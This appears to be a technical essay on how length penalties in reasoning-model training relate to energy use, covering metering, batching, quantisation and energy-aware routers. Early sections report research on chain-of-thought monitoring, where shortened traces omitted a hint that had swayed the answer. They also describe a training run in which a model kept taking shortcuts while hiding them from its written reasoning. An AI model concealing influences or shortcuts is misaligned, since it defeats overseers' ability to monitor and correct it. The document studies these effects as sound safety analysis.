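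The second test added a misleading hint to the question and measured whether a monitoring model could detect from the trace that the hint had changed the answer. Monitoring scores run from 0 to 1. When the hint described the user's views, no score fell by more than 0.08, even with traces up to 70% shorter.

Medical questions gave a different result under the tightest budget, 512 tokens. Here the hint was a sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Scores fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and for one from 0.87 to 0.62. Some shortened traces left the hint out and gave a clinical argument for the same answer. Others mentioned it only as agreeing with a conclusion the model had supposedly reached by itself. Looser budgets usually lowered scores by 0.1 or less.

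Long traces can also be hard to use. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people checking traces for errors found the traces too long and repetitive, and had trouble following self-corrections. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) counts brevity as part of readability, partly because wordy traces make it harder for weaker models to oversee stronger ones.

Shortening removes much of this clutter. *ExpThink* reduced the total number of words such as "but" and "wait" by 78.8%. However, some participants in *When the Chain Breaks* used repetition as a clue to where the model was struggling. Others complained of abrupt jumps between steps, which a length penalty could make more common.

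### A penalty on what the trace says

A penalty on the content of a trace can do more direct damage. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

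*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, so the model was still taking shortcuts but hiding them. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model.

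Unlike this penalty on content, a length penalty applies to how much the model writes, so it does not specifically encourage dropping an admission before any other sentence. The Argon result is therefore a reason to avoid judging the content of reasoning during training, but it is weak evidence about the effects of a length penalty.

### Which harms a better penalty would avoid

If a model learned perfectly from a penalty that accurately reflected all the resources it used, it would keep every step whose benefit outweighed the penalty. It would guess only when reasoning wasn't worth the resources, and would never save tokens by using a tool that consumed more electricity. Misplaced credit, premature guessing and shifted electricity use therefore come from badly designed penalties. Developers can reduce these problems by aiming the penalty at low-value steps, limiting its total size and counting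 more of the work, although no real penalty will be perfect.

Even the ideal model would stop reasoning when another step was worth less than the penalty for taking it, so it would give some wrong answers that longer reasoning would have corrected. Any penalty that shortens useful reasoning has this effect. Relaxing the penalty on hard questions recovers some of the accuracy, but only by allowing more tokens.

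The ideal model would also leave out text that was useful only to a reader. Admitting that a colleague's opinion decided a diagnosis doesn't make the diagnosis more accurate, so under any cost term the admission lowers the reward. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results suggest that such admissions mostly remain after moderate shortening, but a reward for short, correct answers does nothing to preserve them.

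## Metering: how far a token count stands for energy

A length penalty counts every token equally, regardless of its position in the trace or the machine that generates it. But meter readings show that a single model's energy per token can vary several-fold, mainly with how many requests the server handles at once and how long the answers are. Cutting tokens by 40% therefore may not cut electricity use by 40%.

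### Why a token has no fixed energy

A model handles each request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process many of them in parallel. In decode, it writes the output one token at a time, and each token requires the chip to fetch the model's parameters from memory again. For a model with 32 billion parameters of two bytes each, that is 64 GB per token. The arithmetic takes much less time than the fetching, so a chip serving only one request spends most of decode waiting for data from memory.

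Servers reduce this waste by batching, which means working on many requests at once. Each fetch of the parameters then yields one token for every request in the batch. The chip draws more power, but its output rises by a much larger proportion. Chung, Wu and colleagues found in *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) that larger batches could reduce the energy per token to between a third and a fifth of its level with smaller batches.

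Memory limits the size of a batch. The model stores intermediate results for everything it has read and written in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier text for every new token. Each request has its own cache, which grows with the trace. Suppose a chip has 100 GB free for caches and each thousand tokens takes 0.25 GB. It can hold the caches for 400 answers of 1,000 tokens, but only 40 of 10,000. Long answers therefore mean smaller batches, and the chip also has to read more stored context for each new token.

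Chung and colleagues measured both effects on Qwen3-32B, a model that can run with or without reasoning, using a single Nvidia B200 chip. Without reasoning, it answered ordinary chat messages in an average of 627 tokens. With reasoning, it answered graduate-level science questions in an average of 7,035 tokens, 11 times as many. The energy per answer was 23 times as high, at 2,192 joules instead of 95. When both tasks had the same batch limit of 128 requests, each token in the long answers used 1.5 times as much energy as one in the short answers. The shorter answers also left room for batches of up to 512, which raised the ratio to 2.1. The two tasks differ in more than length, but counting tokens alone would have left out about half of the increase.

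### Thinking on and thinking off

In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) compared many more models, 86 in all, whose parameters anyone can download. They metered them on six machines, from a consumer graphics card to a server with eight H100 chips. Their seven benchmarks covered following instructions, general knowledge, science, two kinds of mathematics, programming and tool use. They kept more requests waiting than each machine could serve at once, so the batches stayed as full as memory and the server's limits allowed.

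In 44 cases, the same model was run on the same hardware with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the average benchmark score by a median of 4.5 points. Scores fell in eight of the 44 cases, all involving versions of Alibaba's Qwen, while Nvidia's Nemotron models gained a median of 20.6 points.

At least some of the losses came from limits on output. The limit was between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark, and a response that reached it before giving an answer counted as wrong. Thinking raised the share of requests that hit the limit from 3% to 17%. In the four Qwen set-ups with the largest losses, the share was between 25% and 62%, and much of the extra energy therefore went into traces that never produced an answer.

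Yang and Armour then ran four of the thinking models with limits of up to 128,000 tokens. Going beyond 32,000 raised scores on AIME 2026 by 7 to 25 points and used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from last of the four to first. In the last doubling of the limit, each additional AIME point took 1 Wh for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and 239 Wh for GLM-5.3-Flash. A charge per joule that stopped GLM-5.3-Flash from reasoning further could therefore leave Nemotron-3.5-Lightning almost unaffected.

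Yang and Armour sorted the models into three groups by the memory they need. In every group, the highest score came from a model with thinking on, but a model with thinking off came within five points while using a sixth to a quarter of the energy.

### Comparing models by their tokens

Token counts are a poor guide to which of two models uses less energy. In 18% to 24% of Yang and Armour's pairs of set-ups, the one that wrote fewer tokens used more energy. In an extreme case, two of Google's Gemma models wrote almost the same number of tokens with thinking off, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

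One reason is that models differ in how many parameters they use for each token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters. Chung and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, used 3.56 times less energy per token than an ordinary model with 32 billion.

A larger model can also save energy by needing less reasoning. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2025), in *Beyond Test-Time Compute Strategies*, tested two of Meta's Llama models on multiple-choice questions, one request at a time. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied the energy use of the 1-billion-parameter model by more than 100. When both models answered directly, the 8-billion-parameter model used only 35% to 65% more energy than the smaller one, and its direct answers were more accurate than the smaller model's answers with reasoning.

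A router that counts only tokens can therefore send a query to the wrong model. A length penalty in training is less prone to this error because it compares several answers from the same model. How well the penalty tracks energy depends on whether a long answer uses more energy per token than a short one.

### Late tokens

In Yang and Armour's runs with the higher limits, tokens in the last 8,000-token stretch of output used 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy as those in the first. The server's records suggest that the KV cache was the main cause. Memory stayed almost full throughout, but the number of answers in progress fell to between 19% and 37% of its initial level. Output per second fell to between 19% and 46% of its initial level, while the chips still drew 78% to 94% of their initial power. A machine that draws 94% of its initial power but produces tokens at 19% of its initial rate uses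 4.9 times as much energy per token.

These figures come from four models on tests that elicit long answers. A server with more varied traffic would process the late tokens of one answer alongside the early tokens of others, so its batches might shrink less. The long answer would still take up memory that could have served several short ones.

### One request at a time

In a different experiment, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) found almost no change in energy per token. For *Where Does the Energy Go?*, they ran Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and measured the whole server's power. On AIME problems, turning thinking on raised the average output from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens and the energy per problem from 178 to 313 kilojoules, almost exactly in proportion. On the easier MATH-500, thinking added 21% to both tokens and energy. Even between the shortest and longest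 average outputs, 1,488 and 10,506 tokens, energy per token differed by 0.4%.

The serving conditions explain the disagreement. Luo and colleagues ran these problems one at a time, so a long trace could not shrink the batch. The chips had to fetch all the parameters for every token, and the cache of a single request presumably added little to that. When Yang and Armour served requests one at a time on their eight-chip server, energy per token also barely depended on the workload, differing by at most 8% between AIME and a programming benchmark for any one model.

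| Measurement | Requests at once | Ratio of tokens, longer to shorter | Ratio of energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, MATH-500 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Luo and colleagues, AIME | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Chung and colleagues, same batch limit | up to 128 | 11 | 1.5 |
| Chung and colleagues, largest batches | up to 512 and 128 | 11 | 2.1 |
| Yang and Armour, last stretch against first | as many as would fit | – | 2.0–4.9 |

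Serving one request at a time also raised energy per token by an average of 6.6 times in Yang and Armour's test. One AIME answer with thinking on used 87 Wh in Luo and colleagues' experiment, far above the 4 Wh that Oviedo and colleagues estimate for a long answer from a commercial service. A token count is therefore a good measure of relative energy use for someone running a model alone on their own machine. In a busy data centre, a shorter trace probably cuts the answer's energy by a larger percentage than it cuts the token count.

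The widely reported figure that reasoning uses 30 times as much energy also comes from tests with one request at a time. *The rise of AI reasoning models comes with a big energy tradeoff* (Metz and Bass, 2025) describes the AI Energy Score project, led by Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face and Boris Gamazaychikov of Salesforce. The project gave the same 1,000 prompts to 40 open models. On average, reasoning models used 30 times as much energy as models that couldn't reason or had reasoning turned off. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 used 50 Wh for the whole set with reasoning off and 7,626 Wh with it on. OpenAI's largest open model used 5,313 Wh at its low reasoning setting and 8,504 Wh at its high one, only 60% more.

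Chung and colleagues object that testing one request at a time underuses the chip and inflates the results. This is a good reason not to treat 7.6 Wh per prompt as typical of a commercial service. The objection matters less for the ratio of 30 between energy use with reasoning on and off, because the test inflates both figures.

Different prompts probably explain much of the gap between the multiple of 30 and Yang and Armour's 3.7. The AI Energy Score prompts included simple questions, such as who won the Super Bowl in a particular year, which a model without reasoning can answer in a few words. Several of Yang and Armour's benchmarks consist of hard problems, which models often answer at length even with thinking off (5,991 tokens per AIME problem, for example). The multiple for reasoning is therefore largest on easy questions, where earlier experiments also found the most unnecessary text.

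### What halving a trace saves

Suppose a trace is 32,000 tokens long and the energy per token rises steadily, so that the four quarters of the trace use 1, 1.67, 2.33 and 3 units of energy. The total is 8 units, of which the second half uses 5.33. Stopping after 16,000 tokens therefore saves 50% of the tokens and 67% of the energy.

Researchers disagree about whether most of the surplus reasoning is in the middle of a trace or at the end, but its location doesn't affect how much energy is saved by leaving it out. If the model omits 16,000 tokens from the middle of a 32,000-token trace, the later steps move earlier and the trace ends at position 16,000, just as it would if the tokens were cut from the end. Either way, the model saves energy by never reaching the later positions, where each token takes more energy to generate.

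The same percentage cut saves much more energy on a long trace than on a short one. If energy per token is constant within each quarter, shortening an 8,000-token trace to 4,000 tokens saves 0.5 units. Halving the 32,000-token trace removes four times as many tokens but saves almost 11 times as much energy.

A flat penalty per token doesn't reflect this difference. If it is set at the average for the whole trace, 2 units per 8,000 tokens, it is twice the energy used in the first quarter and two thirds of the energy used in the last. A penalty that rose over the trace would fit this server better but would be wrong for a machine that handles one request at a time.

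The threefold rise in this example is within the range that Yang and Armour measured, but they allowed traces of up to 128,000 tokens. The rise may be smaller over a trace of 32,000 tokens. If energy per token did not rise at all, halving the trace would save exactly half the energy.

### Cheaper tokens, longer traces

An operator can also reduce the energy per token without changing the length of the reasoning, for example by using different hardware. Running the same models, a pair of older RTX A6000 cards used about twice as much energy as a single RTX PRO 6000, while a GH200 used 23% to 39% less. Hardware therefore affects how many joules a token count represents, though it hardly changed the models' order from most to least efficient.

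Another way is quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits so that the chip has less data to move. Yang and Armour compared 28 pairs of models in 16-bit and 8-bit versions. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy on average, and the median change in score was a loss of 0.15 points. The energy figure covers all the energy used on each benchmark, so it includes the effect of any change in answer length.

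Here too, the saving depends on batch size. Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions used 13% to 56% more energy in batches of 8 to 16 requests, because converting between number formats takes extra work and small batches leave the chip underused. In batches of more than 64, the 8-bit versions nearly always used less energy.

Stronger compression can lengthen reasoning. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 3 bits per parameter. One compression method increased the model's average trace on MATH-500 from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 and reduced its accuracy from 85.6% to 47.0%. Energy per token would have to fall by about 78% to offset the extra length, before counting the additional wrong answers. Another 3-bit method lengthened the traces by 32%. Compression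 to 8 bits, or in some cases 4, left length and accuracy close to the original, and larger models were less affected.

In 52% of the wrong answers from the worst-affected version, the model had reached the right answer during its reasoning and then failed to give it. Lotfi and colleagues found that compression disturbed the model's word choices most where the next word was already uncertain, and made words such as "wait" and "alternatively" more likely. Reducing the probability of 50 such words during generation shortened traces by 12% to 23% on average and usually preserved or improved accuracy.

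Developers often compress models after training, which might undo some of the shortening from a length penalty, although Lotfi and colleagues did not test models trained with such a penalty.

### What the meter includes

Most of these measurements cover only the chips that run the model. When Luo and colleagues measured the whole server, the two graphics chips used 55% to 59% of its energy, and the processors, memory, fans and power supplies used the rest.

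What a meter includes can change which machine appears to use less energy. Yang and Armour found that Nvidia's small GB10 computer used 0.61 times as much energy as the RTX PRO 6000 when they counted only the GB10's graphics processor, but 1.03 times as much when they counted its whole chip package, including memory. The reading for the RTX PRO 6000 already included its memory, so the narrower comparison favoured the GB10.

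A data centre also uses energy beyond what the chips running the model draw. Google's accounting for its Gemini apps is the most complete that any large provider has published for text prompts. *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates (Bahi, 2026), lists Google's full figure for a median prompt as 0.24 Wh. Active accelerators (the chips running the model) use 58% of this, and idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures use 10%. Cooling and other building overheads add 9% to the equipment's consumption, or about 8% of the total. The servers' other processors and memory use the remaining quarter or so.

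The narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, counts only active accelerators. It is lower than the 0.14 Wh that accelerators contribute to the full figure of 0.24 Wh, because it comes from heavily used machines in Google's most efficient data centres. Multiplying it by 1.72, the ratio of total energy to the accelerators' share, accounts for the missing equipment but gives only 0.17 Wh, because it doesn't correct for measuring unusually busy machines.

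TokWatt records whether each estimate includes accelerators, the rest of the server, idle capacity, building overhead and hardware manufacturing. Of the 132 estimates with an energy value, 127 include the accelerators and 112 include the rest of the server. Only one fully includes idle capacity, and none includes manufacturing.

After adjusting the estimates to cover the server and the building, Bahi arrives at 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer and 4.7 Wh for a reasoning answer. Five estimates for standard chat services agree to within a factor of 1.8. The reasoning figure is much less certain, because its range is 1.1 to 34 Wh and nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modelling study.

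Metering just the accelerators distorts a cost term only if the ratio of full energy to accelerator energy varies. If the full energy is always 1.72 times the accelerators' energy, a developer can multiply λ by 1.72 and get the same penalty. But the ratio varies for AI agents, which leave the accelerators idle while they run programs or search files. In Luo and colleagues' programming tests, the graphics chips' power fell from about 800 to 150 watts during this work, while the rest of the server stayed busy.

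Agents also reread their earlier work at every step, which a count of output tokens leaves out. Bahi cites an analyst's estimate of 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million tokens reread from the cache. At those rates, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens and rereads a million uses 19.5 Wh for writing and 39 Wh for rereading. The rates are uncertain because no provider discloses how much energy rereading uses. If they are roughly right, a penalty on output tokens doesn't cover most of this agent's energy use, although shorter output would also give the agent less to reread.

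### Models that outsiders cannot meter

Outside researchers can't measure the electricity used by the servers that run closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, so Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* estimates their energy from open models. Researchers measure open models on known hardware, match each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and use the measured power curves to estimate its energy per token. The estimates include the server, idle capacity, cooling and power distribution. They draw on more than 2,400 test runs and 425 million tokens, but they assume that a closed model uses energy like the open models with similar performance.

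The dashboard gives every model the same number of tokens, so its comparisons mainly reflect energy per token, not how much each model writes. To estimate the energy of a real answer, one multiplies energy per token by the number of tokens the model produces. If energy per token is treated as fixed, 40% fewer tokens will always appear to save 40% of the energy, because the method assumes it. Such estimates can help compare services, but they can't show whether shorter reasoning saves electricity in proportion.

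### What one shorter answer saves on a shared server

Dividing a server's energy use by its token count gives the average energy per token. The marginal energy, which is what the server would save per token if one answer were shorter, can be much smaller.

*JouleShare* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the energy used to serve requests separately and together. Eight requests used an average of 8,532 joules in total when served one at a time (1,067 per request) and 1,989 joules when served in a single batch (249 per request). Most of the batch's energy was shared, so there is no obvious way to divide it among the requests.

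To divide the batch's energy among its eight requests, the researchers ran all 255 combinations of them and measured how much energy each request added to each combination. They then averaged these additions over all the orders in which the requests could have joined the batch. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to split shared costs. Splitting the energy by tokens instead, with prompt and output tokens counted equally, assigned about a quarter of it to the wrong requests. In the worst case, it assigned 2,528 joules to a request with an 8,254-token prompt and a Shapley value of 975 joules. It assigned too little to requests with short prompts and long outputs. A length penalty avoids the worst of this error because it counts only output tokens.

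The Shapley value averages over batches of every size, so it still doesn't give the saving from shortening one answer on a busy server. Luo and colleagues got readings that give a rough idea of this saving by sending the Blackwell server chat requests at increasing rates. At one request per second, the whole server drew 1,185 watts and generated 401 tokens per second. At 16 requests per second, it drew 1,375 watts and generated 1,494 tokens per second. The extra 1,093 tokens per second took 190 more watts, or 0.17 joules per token. The average at the higher rate was 0.92 joules per token, more than five times as much.

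The same readings suggest that if every answer got shorter but the operator kept the same servers running, electricity use would fall much less than the token count. When the rate fell from eight requests per second to four, the server generated 20% fewer tokens but drew only 2% less power, because a running server uses most of its electricity whether or not it is working at full capacity. Shorter answers would not have exactly the same effect as fewer requests, since they also free memory, and the readings cover only one model on one machine.

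Cutting tokens saves close to the average energy per token only if the operator serves the same requests with fewer machines. A 20% fall in tokens could then let the operator shut down one server in five, and the saving would include that server's idle power and its share of the cooling. If the operator fills the spare capacity with new requests instead, the servers use about as much electricity as before.

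## Systems trained on measured energy

Token counts measure electricity use imperfectly, so a developer might prefer to train a reasoning model on measured energy. No published study appears to have used measured energy in a reasoning model's own reward. The closest systems are routers, which use metered energy to learn which model should answer a question but don't change how that model reasons.

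### A tournament of nine models

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a router on records of how much energy different models used to answer the same questions. For example, one model solved an arithmetic problem with 82 joules, while another used 2,864. To collect the records, they gave about 3,000 questions from seven benchmarks to each of nine models and logged the chip's power as the models answered. Seven of the models were ordinary ones with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 and 32 billion.

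The router is itself a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a question and writes a letter that stands for one of the nine. It first learned to imitate the best choice for each of 2,050 training questions, which was the model that got the answer right with the least energy. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, using this reward:

right answer: 2 − λ × (rank − 1) ÷ 8

wrong answer: −1

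The nine models are ranked on each question by the energy they used, from 1 for the least to 9 for the most. With λ at 0.4, a right answer earns between 1.6 and 2. Training used the outcomes already in the tournament records, so the models didn't have to answer again.

On 913 other questions, the main version of the router used 23% less energy than UniRoute and was nearly as accurate. UniRoute is an existing router that weighs a model's past errors on similar questions against its cost. The last column below divides energy by accuracy, so it includes the energy spent on wrong answers.

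| Policy | Accuracy | Energy per answer | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Gemma 2, 2 billion | 42.2% | 110 J | 260 J |
| Always Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 64.0% | 282 J | 440 J |
| Router trained on energy | 60.9% | 1,692 J | 2,778 J |
| UniRoute | 61.8% | 2,192 J | 3,547 J |
| Always DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 79.1% | 4,128 J | 5,219 J |

The comparison with UniRoute makes the new router look better than it is. Sending every question to Qwen2.5 would have given more right answers for a sixth of the energy. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that Qwen2.5 scored only 26.2% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and that they wanted to know whether a router could spread work across the pool. But a very simple rule, sending BBH questions to the smaller DeepSeek-R1 and everything else to Qwen2.5, would have done that better, scoring 70.9% at 816 J per answer. The training questions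 showed the same gap on BBH, so a developer could have found this rule without seeing the test results.

Siddiqui and colleagues also report a sharp rise in energy near 60% accuracy. The routers that scored about 57% used around 300 J per answer, while those between 58% and 62% used 800 to 2,200 J. The ordinary models in the pool averaged less than 300 J and the reasoning models more than 4,000 J, so even occasional use of reasoning models greatly raises a router's average. MATH-500 made up 13% of the questions but about half of the main router's energy use. Qwen2.5 reached 64% without a similar rise, so the threshold is specific to these routers and doesn't reflect the difficulty of the questions.

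### When training collapsed

Some versions of the router stopped distinguishing between questions. One, with λ kept at 0.3 throughout, sent every question to Llama 3.1, an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 57.3% overall but only 36.9% on MATH-500, half the main router's 73.8%. Another version, trained only through the imitation stage, overused the smallest model and scored 50.2%. Three runs with λ at 0.7 ended with scores between 38% and 43%.

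λ had little effect on energy use. Three routers first learned to imitate a different target, the largest model that answered each question correctly. They were then trained by reinforcement learning with a λ of 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0, and all three still averaged between 5,000 and 5,130 J per answer.

The reward and the algorithm help explain this. In the imitation stage, the best choice of model is the same for any λ above 0 and up to 1. In the reinforcement stage, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels λ on any question where every sampled choice leads to a right answer, as it does with length penalties. If the router makes the same choice in every attempt, all the rewards are equal and it learns nothing from the question.

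Chance also affects the scores: three routers that imitated identical targets scored 45.6%, 46.8% and 50.2%. Given that variation, the router's 0.9-point deficit against UniRoute means little, and a small advantage might mean little too. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested 20 trained versions, including the main router, on the same 913 questions.

### What ranks and equal failures hide

Ranking keeps the penalty within fixed limits, so one extremely long answer can't dominate training. But it ignores the size of the differences in energy use. Siddiqui and colleagues give an example with four models that use 85, 95, 280 and 3,800 J. Their penalties are 0, λ/3, 2λ/3 and λ, so going from 85 to 95 J raises the penalty as much as going from 280 to 3,800 J.

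The same thing happens in the pool's most important comparison, between Qwen2.5, with an average rank of 6, and the smaller DeepSeek-R1, with an average rank of 8. If Qwen2.5 has a 90% chance of answering correctly, the reward favours DeepSeek-R1 once its own chance exceeds 93.4%, although it uses nearly 15 times the energy. If the penalty were instead proportional to joules, with the same maximum of 0.4 for the model that uses the most, the reward would not favour DeepSeek-R1 even if it were certain to be right.

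Because every wrong answer scores −1, the reward also ignores the energy used on failures. On MATH-500 problems, the largest reasoning model uses an average of 9,080 J per answer and the smallest model uses 168 J, but a wrong answer from either scores the same. When no model can solve a question, the router therefore has no incentive to choose one that uses less energy.

The fixed score for wrong answers ensures that none scores higher than a right one, but applying the energy penalty to wrong answers too would have preserved this ordering. With λ at 0.4, a right answer would still score at least 1.6 and a wrong one at most −1. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) includes the full energy of failures by dividing the total energy of all attempts by the number of tasks the agent completed.

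### The router's own energy

The 1,692 J covers only the model that answers. In measurements on four questions, the new router's decision took about 30 J per question in one session and a few hundred in another, on the same type of chip. UniRoute doesn't generate text to make its choice, so a 300 J decision would cancel 60% of the new router's 500 J advantage.

Training the router took 0.32 to 0.40 kWh, excluding the tournament. The nine models used about 10.7 kWh to answer the training questions, based on averages reported by Siddiqui and colleagues, or roughly 30 times as much. The router would have to handle about 85,000 questions before its energy savings over UniRoute equaled both amounts combined if each routing decision took 30 J, and about 200,000 if it took 300 J.

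### Learning from live answers

GreenServ avoids the tournament. Ziller, Ilager and colleagues (2026), in *GreenServ*, treat routing as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of the one it chose. The program notes each question's task type, subject cluster and reading difficulty, picks one of 16 models, and then learns from the accuracy and metered energy of the answer:

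reward = (1 − λ) × accuracy − λ × energy

Unlike the ranked reward, this formula penalizes the amount of energy used, in wrong answers as well as right ones. A wrong answer that used little energy can therefore outscore a right one that used a lot if λ is high enough. The effect of a given λ also depends on the unit of energy, since a watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

With λ at 0.4, GreenServ used about 165 Wh for 2,500 questions, or 238 J each. That was 31% less than choosing models at random and 77% less than always using the most accurate model. Its accuracy was about 0.65, against 0.51 for random choice, on a scale whose ends were set by weak and strong reference models. Routing took less than 8 milliseconds per question. In a single run, GreenServ also beat the best trade-offs between accuracy and energy available from any fixed model, a harder test than random choice. However, none of the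 16 models was a reasoning model. When Siddiqui and colleagues adapted GreenServ to their own pool, it scored 56.7% at 277 J, which was worse than the score from always choosing Qwen2.5, which used almost the same energy.

A router can also adjust λ while it runs. *GAR* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) sets a limit on average carbon emissions per request, then raises λ when the average over the last 100 requests is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. If emissions are 20% over the limit, λ rises by 0.01 after the next request. The router estimates emissions from each model's energy use and the current electricity supply, and it considers only models it expects to meet minimum standards of accuracy and speed. The limit applies to the average, so total emissions can still grow with the number of requests.

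### Choosing the model and the thinking time

None of these routers sets how long a model reasons. In *Energy-Aware Routing to Large Reasoning Models*, Ellis-Mohr, Hartman and Varshney (2026) analyse one that would, but don't train or test it. They assume a data centre that runs on a fluctuating supply such as solar power, with a battery and a backup source. Each task has a deadline and a maximum chance of error. The router looks for the model and thinking time that meet both with the least energy, and the overall aim is to use as little backup energy as possible.

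They calculate how much backup energy a simple version needs, one that starts every task as soon as it arrives. Let μ be the average surplus of supply over demand in each period, and σ the typical size of the random fluctuations. Over a large number of periods T, the expected backup energy is approximately

- σ² ÷ 2μ if there is a surplus
- σ × √(2T ÷ π) if supply and demand balance
- |μ| × T + σ² ÷ 2|μ| if there is a shortage

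Suppose demand averages 100 kWh an hour and σ is 20 kWh. Over 10,000 hours, the centre needs about 10,200 kWh of backup if supply averages 99 kWh an hour, 1,600 if it averages 100, and 200 if it averages 101. These figures assume a battery with no maximum capacity.

Long reasoning raises σ² disproportionately because σ² includes the average squared energy of a task. A hundred tasks an hour at 1 kWh each add 100 to σ², while ten tasks at 10 kWh add 1,000 for the same total demand. Shortening the longest traces would therefore reduce the need for backup more than saving the same energy across short ones. The analysis assumes that the router knows how long each model needs to reach the required accuracy and can stop it exactly then, which the training experiments show is the difficult part.

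### Right answers per joule

A ratio of accuracy to energy seems to offer a way to choose the thinking time without setting λ. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, define utility per joule as the number of right answers divided by the total energy of all answers. They tested three reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MATH-500 and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and capped the reasoning at 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens. For Qwen3-8B on an H100 chip, the results were:

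| Cap on reasoning | MATH-500 accuracy | Energy | ARC-Challenge accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 tokens | 26.0% | 317 J | 90.0% | 273 J |
| 256 tokens | 39.0% | 1,025 J | 93.7% | 950 J |
| 1,024 tokens | 68.8% | 2,351 J | 94.0% | 1,170 J |

This model gave the most correct answers per joule with a cap of 64 tokens on both tests. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did best on this measure at 256 tokens on MATH-500 and 64 on ARC-Challenge, while an 8-billion-parameter one did best at 64 on MATH-500 and 256 on ARC-Challenge. The highest cap always gave the best accuracy but never the most correct answers per joule. A newer chip, the H200, used 17% to 28% less energy, but the best cap stayed the same in every case.

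The ratio is a poor objective on its own, because it favours answers that use little energy even when most of them are wrong. Maximising it would mean setting a cap that makes Qwen3-8B fail three quarters of the MATH-500 problems. In the router's tournament, it would mean choosing Gemma 2, which was wrong more often than right.

Subtracting a penalty for energy gives more sensible results. If a correct answer is valued at 5,000 J, the net value for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 is 983 J with a 64-token cap, 925 J with a 256-token cap and 1,089 J with the highest cap, so long reasoning is worthwhile. On ARC-Challenge, the lowest cap is best by a wide margin. The same penalty therefore leads to different reasoning lengths on different tasks, which a fixed cap can't do. A rule that compared each cap only with the next one would stop too early on MATH-500, because the net value falls before it rises.

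Even the highest token cap tested is far below the thousands of tokens these models normally write, so the tests don't show where longer reasoning stops being worth the energy it uses.

### Why reasoning models don't yet train on joules

*Can We Optimize the Performance-Carbon Emission Break-Even Point?* is the nearest attempt to change a model's own behaviour with an energy term. It trained three ordinary models with a penalty based on estimated energy per step. Across nine combinations of model and subject, emissions changed by between −3.5% and +3.3%, and rose in four. For two of the models, the estimate depended entirely on the number of arithmetic operations, calculated from array sizes. Training changes a model's parameter values but not those sizes, so the penalty apparently gave training nothing to improve. Fewer output tokens would reduce the number of operations, but the penalty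 didn't cover output length.

Energy meters can be too imprecise to use directly in a reward. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) describes an AI system that rewrites programs for graphics chips, with energy as a tie-breaker between equally fast versions. Because the chip's meter is noisy and covers the whole device, the reward uses an estimate based on counts of the chip's operations. The problem would be greater in reinforcement learning for a reasoning model, because a server generates many practice attempts at once and the meter measures only their total energy. The developer would need a formula to divide that total among the attempts. The simplest formula would divide it in proportion to each attempt's token count. A more accurate one would assign more energy to later tokens, using a curve measured beforehand on the servers that will run the model.

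### How many shorter answers repay the training

Any such training also uses electricity. Morrison and colleagues found that generating practice attempts used 87% of the 98,464 kWh consumed in the final stages of training Olmo 3's larger reasoning model. Most of the rest went into updating the parameters, on chips that spent about three quarters of the time waiting for attempts to finish. For the 7-billion-parameter version, generating attempts used 6,114 of 8,524 kWh.

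Repeating the larger model's final training stages just to add a cost term would use 98,464 kWh. Chung and colleagues measured an average of 4,625 J per reasoning answer across models on B200 chips. Multiplying by 2.09, the factor Morrison and colleagues use for the rest of the server and the data centre, gives 2.7 Wh. If the cost term cuts this by 40% and operators run fewer servers as a result, each answer uses 1.07 Wh less, and about 92 million answers would offset the energy used in training. A service that gives 100 million long answers a day would reach that total within a day, but an organisation that runs its own model for 10,000 answers a day would need 25 years.

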